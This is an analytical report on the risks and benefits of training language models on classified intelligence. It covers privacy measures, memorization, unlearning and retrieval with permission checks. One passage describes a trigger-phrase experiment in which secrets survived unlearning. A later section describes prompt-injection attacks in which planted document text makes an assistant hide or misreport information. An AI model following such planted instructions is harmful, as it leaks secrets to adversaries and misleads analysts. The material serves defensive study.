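Private training can also make a model more likely to invent facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned adapters for a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They asked it to write articles on AI topics too recent for its original training data, and checked each claim. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter no better than before fine-tuning.

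On science topics, the privately trained models often had better (lower) perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims. An agency that checked only perplexity might conclude that private training had worked well.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With differential privacy at ε = 13 or lower, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. The experiment was small, with five facts at each level of repetition, so the thresholds would differ for a large archive.

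Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested how well private fine-tuning hides which records were in the training data. They mainly used a model with 1 billion parameters and a strong membership inference attack, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over four fine-tuning methods were:

| Fine-tuning data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
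|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the model's general training data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Different from it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data leaks more when it resembles the model's earlier training data, even if it wasn't part of that data. But the difference is small, and training only the model's last layer gave the opposite result at ε = 8. Adapters offered the best protection overall. The attack worked best for someone who could train a similar model on similar data. When the attacker had only the base model for comparison, the attack's averages at ε = 8 fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. A foreign service might lack suitable data, but another office in the same agency might have it.

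They recommend values of ε below 0.1. But if δ is negligible, differential privacy by definition limits any test for a single record to a score of about 0.525 at ε = 0.1, and the measured averages were well above that. Something else must have raised the scores, perhaps differences between the texts inside and outside the training data or a flaw in how the experiment applied the method, so they are a poor basis for choosing ε.

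### Two models that check each other

Segal and colleagues claim provable protection with almost no loss of accuracy. They split the training data in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half. To choose the next token, software uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each possible token. If the clerk's job appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half will usually give it a low probability, and the software uses that.

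Taking the lower of the two models' probabilities for each token doesn't work well, because a model that is nearly certain of one token must give all the others very low probabilities. In an example with ten possible tokens, one model gives a memorized token a probability of 0.91 and the other gives it 0.10. Taking the lower value for every token and rescaling still leaves the memorized token at 0.53. Segal and colleagues first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which lowers the result to 0.15. They also keep only the ten most influential changes that fine-tuning made at each step and use the base model's values for the rest.

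They tested this on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers. Attackers recovered 73% of the complete numbers from an unprotected 7-billion-parameter model and less than 0.1% with the protection. The protected model predicted the next token in new text slightly more accurately than a model trained on one half. Some memorization remained, since the protected models still predicted tokens from their training texts better than would be expected for unseen texts.

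The proof holds only if at least one of the two models was never trained on the secret in any wording. If a source appears in dozens of reports, engineers would have to find them all and put them in the same half of the training data. The protection also applies only to the models' combined answers, so a thief who copied one model's weights would have an ordinary fine-tuned model. Segal and colleagues assume an attacker who can only query the finished system, so their method protects better against leaks between users than against theft.

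### When a Top Secret file gets into a Secret model

Suppose engineers fine-tune a model for users with Secret clearance, and a month later someone notices that the training data included the Top Secret version of the Port Calder report. The agency would need to take the model offline and search its logs for answers that had already exposed the clerk, because repairing the model can't undo those disclosures. It would also have to find every backup and checkpoint, and any other model that engineers had built from this one or trained on its answers.

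Retraining without the misfiled report is the most reliable repair. The engineers go back to a copy of the model that never trained on the report and continue from there. If training made several passes over the archive, they need a copy from early in the first pass, or they must start again from the base model. The new model can't contain anything from the report itself, but it can still learn the secret from a summary that repeats it. The agency also has to test the new model from the beginning. It can reduce the work in advance by dividing the archive into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a misfiled document affects only one model.

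If the engineers used an adapter and left the base model unchanged, they can delete the adapter and train a new one. This is also retraining, but they already have a clean model to start from. Deleting the adapter also removes everything it learned from the other reports. A separate adapter for each compartment would limit that loss to one compartment. If they merged the adapter into the base weights, they need an untouched copy of the base model. They could also subtract the adapter's changes, but only if they kept the exact adapter and nobody had trained the merged model further.

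Unlearning tries to remove the secret without starting again. A simple version, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

L_keep − λ · L_forget

where L_keep is its error on material it should retain, L_forget is its error on the misfiled report, and λ sets the balance. Lowering this total makes the model worse at predicting the report. Since L_forget can grow without limit, the training can also damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces this problem by pushing less as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

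*Memorization Is Not Extraction* tested both methods on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. It planted one set of secrets in ordinary documents and another after a special trigger phrase, ran each method until a standard check indicated that the model had forgotten both sets, and then tried to extract them.

| Model and method | Ordinary secrets recovered | Secrets recovered with the trigger | Perplexity on other text, before and after |
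|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, NPO | 2% | 81% | 22.5, 28.4 |
| Pythia, gradient difference | 4% | 100% | 22.5, 42.8 |
| Qwen, NPO | 12% | 100% | 21.3, 21.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 8% | 100% | 21.3, 60.2 |

Before unlearning, the recovery rates for the ordinary secrets were 92% for Pythia and 83% for Qwen, so the methods did suppress what they targeted. But the check never used the trigger, and the documents containing it were still in the material to retain, so unlearning helped preserve the leak. The researchers had hidden these secrets on purpose, but an agency could get a similar result by accident if it unlearned the misfiled report and kept another that mentioned the clerk in a different context.

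Later training may make a model reveal a secret it had stopped giving out. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters on the email addresses of Enron employees, then on unrelated text until the models gave fewer of the addresses. Further fine-tuning, for which the researchers supplied no real addresses, raised recovery of the addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. The largest gain was from 42% to 63%. A matching model that had never seen those addresses stayed at 13% after the same fine-tuning. The models trained on the addresses had evidently retained information about them that direct questions did not reveal.

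The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random strings, probably because work email addresses follow patterns that a model can relearn. It also nearly disappeared after unlearning with NPO. Further fine-tuning raised recovery only from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning, and recovery stayed at 32.0% after stronger unlearning. This is encouraging for unlearning, but even the stronger version left nearly a third of the addresses recoverable without any further fine-tuning.

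Other tests suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which later fine-tuning reversed apparent forgetting. They also cite audits from 2025 and 2026 that could still recover or decode information after direct questions had mostly stopped working. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* also cites cases in which light training on loosely related public text brought back supposedly forgotten passages word for word.

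In the Port Calder case, unlearning could at most reduce the danger while engineers retrained the model. The agency should keep treating the old weights as Top Secret, because it couldn't show that unlearning had removed the information about the clerk's job. If it had to keep using the weights, even only for users with Top Secret clearance, it should test them again after every update, since fine-tuning on harmless data might make the secret easier to extract.

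## More accurate models against greater exposure

The defense official who described the plan to O'Donnell expected training on classified data to make models more accurate and effective at certain tasks. For example, Aalok Mehta said a model might learn to spot the clues in an image that an analyst would notice, or to link a new report to what the agency already knows about the subject's history. No public results show how large either gain would be.

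### Skills and facts

Recognising a missile launcher under a net is a skill that a model can learn by training on thousands of labelled images. A model that can't distinguish a launcher's outline from a truck's would gain little from a manual on launchers in the prompt. The case for training on classified images is strongest when they come from a sensor whose images look nothing like commercial ones.

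Unfamiliar text formats can also require model training, though conversion software solves part of this problem. According to German, Brian Raymond's company, Unstructured, turns handwritten field notes and unusual classified file formats into text that a retrieval system can search.

Linking a report to earlier events mostly requires facts. Suppose a 2019 report describes crates unloaded from a freighter called the *Merle*, and a shipping register shows that the *Merle* is now the *Halden Star*. If software puts both documents in the prompt with the Port Calder report, an ordinary model can probably make the connection. Finding them is harder because a search for "Halden Star" may return the register but miss the 2019 report. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that search repeatedly, so a system that found the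 register could then search for the *Merle*.

An experienced analyst might remember the *Merle* without searching. A model trained on the archive might also make the link from its weights, or it might be able to recite the 2019 report but not connect it to anything.

### What training on military text has achieved

The closest public evidence comes from models trained on unclassified military documents. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 107 million tokens of US doctrine and government publications. They then trained it on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and ten years of defence news, mixed with general examples, and finally trained it to prefer good answers to flawed ones.

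Their test had 973 multiple-choice questions with four options each and 2,638 open questions, which another model scored out of 100.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary chat version | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| Base version after training on the documents only | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| Base version after all the military training | 86.0 | 64.5 |
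| Qwen3-30B, no military training | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, no military training | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The military model scored about 9 points higher than the ordinary chat version on both kinds of question, enough to beat a model almost four times as large. The chat version is the fairest baseline because the military model also had general chat training. GPT-5 still did better without any special training, though it also screened the test questions, which may have favoured it. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, so an agency that wants accuracy might get more from a newer general model than from fine-tuning a small one.

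Park and colleagues kept the passages behind the test questions out of the training data. The gain therefore came mainly from general skill and background knowledge, although doctrine manuals repeat one another, so some of the tested material may have appeared in the training data anyway. If the same holds for intelligence reports, an agency could train on the less sensitive part of its archive and still get better answers about the rest. The defence company Hanwha Systems paid for nearly all of the work and employs three of the researchers.

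FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, report that a 20-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 on military tasks after fine-tuning on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They ran four test sets, covering infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, at three levels of reasoning effort. The tuned model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

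"Matched" overstates the result, because a tie here means only that the difference was not significant. On the cyber set, which has only 142 questions, the tuned model at medium effort made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and this still counted as a tie. At high effort, the tuned model made about 35% fewer errors than GPT-5 on infantry questions and about 69% more on medicine. The researchers work for the company that sells the model, they keep the test questions and absolute scores private, and a third model graded the answers. The headline comparison also doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the ability the base model already had.

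In the study, accuracy on military questions was best, with the least damage to general ability, after five to ten passes over the data. Repeated secrets leak far more often than rare ones, so an agency that trained its model this way would probably raise both the model's accuracy and the risk of extraction.

A French project, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained defence knowledge and skill at defence tasks without losing general ability.

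These results apply only partly to classified intelligence. The base models had probably already seen some of this public material, so secret reports might give them more new information. But doctrine is written to teach, so it repeats and explains its main ideas, while an intelligence report may mention a fact once and explain nothing. None of these tests involved satellite images, and none of the three projects was designed to measure how much of the training data an attacker could extract.

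### Training and retrieval on the same questions

Bhatt and colleagues, who argue for access rules, state that fine-tuning embeds domain knowledge in a model more effectively than retrieval does, citing a single 2024 case study on agriculture. The 2025 survey, however, cites evaluations in which retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning for both old and new knowledge. Bhatt and colleagues see retrieval as a complement to a fine-tuned model and add that fine-tuning makes answers cheaper because prompts can be shorter.

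Two experiments from 2026 help explain the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on events from 2024, after the models' general training. Each question had four options and required combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No help | Trained on the articles | Retrieval | Trained on questions and answers |
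|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Training on the articles themselves, which most resembles training a model on an archive of reports, added only 4 to 7 points, even after twenty passes, while retrieval added about 40. Training on questions and answers did best, but its lead is hard to interpret. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both about the same passages, so the tuned models may have been trained on questions very similar to those in the test. These models could also only choose from the options given, whereas an analyst's assistant must write its own answers.

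Even if the lead in accuracy is real, the training needed to achieve it increases the risk of leaks. Someone would have to turn the classified reports into thousands of questions and answers that repeat each fact in different words. That variety makes a fact easier for the model to use, and so easier for an unauthorized person to get with an ordinary question.

The result was different in medicine. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared a general model of 4 billion parameters with a version trained on medical material, each with and without retrieval. On 1,273 questions from a US medical licensing exam, the general model scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with retrieval. The medical model scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with retrieval. Only the difference between the models was statistically significant.

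Exam questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, so a retrieved passage rarely contains the answer. Yang and colleagues instead asked about events described in articles that their library held. The two results are compatible because retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact, and training helps most when it lacks a skill. Buskila's comparison is imperfect, however, because the medical model was trained on a different collection from the one used for retrieval. He also warns that larger models may make better use of retrieved passages.

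Interpreting a satellite image is like making a diagnosis, while asking how many crates came ashore is like asking about an event. But the medical model improved by training on medicine in general, without the records of the patients in the exam. Teaching a model to analyze intelligence may likewise require much less classified material than the Pentagon's plan suggests.

### Retrieval with permission checks

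In a retrieval system for classified work, the permission check comes before the model receives anything. Software turns the analyst's question into a list of numbers q that represents its meaning, and it has already done the same for each passage d in the library. It scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

s(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

For user u, it then selects the k highest-scoring passages from those whose access list A(d) includes u. Suppose k is 2, an analyst with a Secret clearance asks about the crates at Port Calder, and the library contains four relevant passages (the scores are invented):

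| Passage | Score | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Report that a dock clerk counted the crates | 0.91 | People in the compartment |
| Report giving only the crate count | 0.88 | Secret |
| Register entry for the *Halden Star* | 0.74 | Secret |
| Newspaper article about the port | 0.60 | Anyone |

The software removes the compartmented report and puts the crate count and the register entry in the prompt. The model can't reveal the clerk's job because it never received that information. The software has to check permissions before it chooses the two best passages. Otherwise the analyst would get one passage where she normally gets two, and she could guess that a secret report exists.

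German describes three of the companies that sell parts of such systems. Unstructured prepares the documents. Arize AI tests and monitors the pipeline for errors and invented answers. Ask Sage supplies the interface where users ask questions, and it had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 government agencies in April 2026. These subscriptions show that agencies find the approach usable, but they don't measure accuracy or how often the permission checks fail.

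The companies also profit when agencies decide to keep secrets out of a model's weights. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, estimated the market at about $2 billion, and the analytics company BigBear.ai bought Ask Sage for $250 million. This financial interest is a reason to check the companies' account independently, but their central point, that a model can't memorize reports it never trained on, holds regardless of who makes it.

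### How retrieval goes wrong

Retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it faithfully. An analyst can at least open the source and see that it concerns, for example, a different ship.

The permission check can fail when the markings or access lists behind it are wrong. If an officer files the compartmented report as Secret, the software will show the clerk's job to anyone with a Secret clearance who asks a suitable question. Good search makes old filing mistakes more dangerous because it makes misfiled documents easy to find. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot discovered it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

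Labels that are too strict also do harm, because the software hides reports that analysts need. The Pentagon has admitted that its labels are poor, and the October memo that launched its classification pilot blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction", Lawrence reported. An agency that trained models within access limits would depend on the same labels. It would have to retrain after a labeling error, while the operator of a retrieval system can correct the label before the next question.

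A document can contain planted instructions. Bhatt and colleagues describe an email that tricks an assistant into hiding a revenue figure in a meeting date, an attack that relies on retrieval. They explain that the usual defences are unreliable. Filters on incoming text can miss a disguised instruction because the user's own manager might make the same request for the figure. Fixing the assistant's plan in advance stops a document from changing the plan, but the attack still works if the plan already includes looking up information and drafting a reply.

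Intelligence archives are unusually exposed to this attack because they contain captured files and intercepted messages, some of which an adversary wrote. On an isolated network, the assistant cannot email a secret to that adversary. But a planted sentence could still make the assistant misreport a document, for example by saying that the *Halden Star* carried grain, or include a restricted detail in a summary that later goes to allies.

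**Someone with less clearance gets the answer.** A check on the person asking doesn't cover the people who will read the result. Suppose an officer in the compartment asks an AI assistant to improve a paper she is writing with a colleague outside the compartment. The assistant may draw on the clerk's report because she is allowed to read it, and her colleague then finds the detail in the shared text. Bhatt and colleagues want the assistant to use only documents that everyone with access to the paper may open. For a message the officer will review before sending, it could instead ask for her explicit consent.

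This rule prevents the leak as long as the software can identify the readers. It can't prevent a leak when the officer copies an answer into a briefing a month later. Officers made this mistake long before AI. One advantage of retrieval is that the software can attach each passage's marking to the answer.

### Four designs compared

The table assumes that the base model contains no secrets and that engineers follow each design correctly.

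| Design | Likely gain | Who could receive a secret | Loss if someone steals the system | Correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Skills and some facts from the whole archive | Anyone who can question it | Whatever the thief can extract about any report | Retrain the model that everyone uses |
| One model per level | Skills and facts up to that level, across compartments | People with the clearance but no need-to-know | For the top model, almost the same as for a shared one | Retrain every model that used the report |
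| An adapter per compartment | Skills and facts from one compartment | Members, plus anyone the software admits by mistake | Whatever the thief can extract from the stolen adapters | Retrain one adapter |
| Retrieval alone | Facts that the search can find, but no new skills | Anyone whom a wrong label or a shared answer reaches | Nothing secret from the weights, but full documents from the library | Correct the label or delete the document |

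An agency that trains a model has to guard the trained weights as well as its archive, so training also adds to the theft risk, even though retrieval looks worst in the theft column. A search library adds a second copy of the archive's material too, unless the agency builds it directly on the archive.

Retrieval is clearly better for handling corrections, which are routine in intelligence work. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. If the clerk later admits that he counted nine crates, not eleven, a librarian can replace the report in a minute, but a trained model may keep giving the old number.

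An agency could combine two designs by training a model on public doctrine and unclassified images to improve its skills, then supplying the secret facts by retrieval. This keeps secrets out of the weights and would probably capture much of the gain that Park and colleagues measured. If the model can learn a skill only from classified images, the agency could train an adapter on them and limit its use to people allowed to see those images. This would add the skill with less exposure than a shared model.

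### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026, two months before O'Donnell's article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole department. The memo (Department of War, 2026) calls military AI a race and says to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment normally means that a model does what people intend. The memo doesn't mention leaks from trained models, so applying this sentence to them goes beyond its text.

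But its orders on data point in that direction. It counts operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work among America's main advantages, because no other military can replicate it. It requires catalogues of data at every classification level, and offices that refuse a request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. It tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers to data sharing as operational risks.

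The argument for more accurate models has force, because a report left unread in a compartment protects nobody, and a missed link between two shipments can lead to deaths. Those losses happen whether or not anyone trains a model, while a leak from a trained model is still only a possibility, which researchers have measured only on unclassified data. If an adversary trains on its own intelligence and gains an edge, American caution won't have kept anyone safe. Agencies outside the Pentagon also face pressure to move faster. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the president had directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build close relationships with leading AI companies.

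However, speed is a better argument for using AI in general than for training it on secrets. The Hegseth memo requires the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Training makes that deadline harder to meet. An agency with ten compartments and three suppliers, each releasing four models a year, would have to train and test 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 adapters a year to keep up. With retrieval, it could connect each new model to the same library, though it would still have to test the combination.

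Some of the quickest gains need no secret training data. An unnamed US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of agents, email access and a way to connect other software to GenAI.mil.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, criticises the memo for treating governance requirements as obstacles to deployment. She is writing about contract limits on surveillance and weapons, but need-to-know is also a rule that slows people down on purpose. The memo keeps some of that rule by letting the AI office release data only to cleared users with a valid purpose and in line with security guidelines. It also creates a Pentagon board that can waive requirements Congress didn't write, but the board presumably can't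 waive the president's classification order.

### The case for training within limits

Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager for classified communications, supports training models on classified material under tight control. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, he describes training a model in three stages, first on unclassified military text, then on a curated classified library inside an isolated network, and finally on corrections and rankings from cleared analysts. The finished model must find and cite documents that support each answer, and may not answer from memory.

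This gives analysts a model that is used to their vocabulary and formats, along with sources they can check. Stackpole reports no measurements, and his assurance that isolation prevents leaks applies only to the outside world, not to colleagues inside who have the wrong clearance. The ban on answering from memory would reduce accidental leaks, but the secrets would still be in the weights, where a determined user or a thief might reach them. If the model must take every fact from a retrieved document, the only justification for training it on classified material is the skills this adds.

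Bhatt and colleagues also support training within limits. Their access rule would block anyone without the right clearance, but the model an agency can share widely under that rule may not be the one it wanted.

### The case for keeping secrets out

Raymond's warning about compartments puts him in this camp, along with Chaillan, whose company, Ask Sage, lets commercial models read restricted documents without being trained on them. Both men had a commercial stake in this design, although Chaillan left Ask Sage in February.

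The main strength of the case against training on secrets is that it doesn't depend on forecasts. An agency that trains on secrets is betting that nobody will invent a better extraction method while the secrets still matter, which can be decades if they concern a human source. Differential privacy could limit that risk, but it would make the model less accurate, which may defeat the purpose of the training.

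Emily Harding's Catch-22, in which a model with too little information can't do its job, also applies to retrieval. If the 2019 report on the *Merle* is in a compartment the analyst can't access, the software won't find it and she will miss the connection. A shared model trained on everything might suggest the connection, a benefit the other designs give up. Agencies have always addressed this problem by having someone who is allowed to read both reports notice the link and decide what to pass on, and retrieval could help that person work faster.

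In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins (2026) call for the government to rebuild its own capacity to run the data systems that military models learn from, because it mostly rents the technology and has limited control over it. Under their proposal, the government would still buy commercial products and accept higher costs at first. The proposal is compatible with any of the three positions, but it would matter most for training, where a supplier's engineers come closest to the data.

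### Facts that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about quantities nobody has published, most importantly how much classified training adds to a leading model that already has good retrieval. An agency could measure this by giving the same new questions to four versions of one model: the ordinary model, the model with retrieval, a version trained on unclassified military material with retrieval, and a version trained on classified reports with retrieval. Cleared analysts would grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the last two scored about the same, the case for putting secrets in the weights would be very weak. The Pentagon's planned trial on commercial satellite images could partly answer the question if it includes a retrieval baseline.

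The rate of leaks in ordinary use is just as uncertain, and published leak rates vary by more than a factor of ten. Suppose the classified version answers three more questions in every hundred correctly, and one answer in 100,000 gives a compartmented fact to someone who isn't cleared for it. The agency then gets 3,000 extra correct answers for each leak. That trade could be very good if the answers concern enemy missile sites and the leaks concern old troop movements, but very bad if the answers save an analyst ten minutes each and a leak exposes the Port Calder clerk. With one leak in a million answers, the agency would get 30,000 extra correct answers for each leak.

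People who favour speed also assume that delay is harmful, and people who favour retrieval assume that labels are mostly right. An agency could check both assumptions by reviewing past failures and counting how many involved a skill analysts lacked, a report they couldn't find, or a report they weren't allowed to see. Training a model might have helped with the missing skills, and better search with the hard-to-find reports. For the restricted reports, the agency, not a model, would first have to decide whether the access rule was right.
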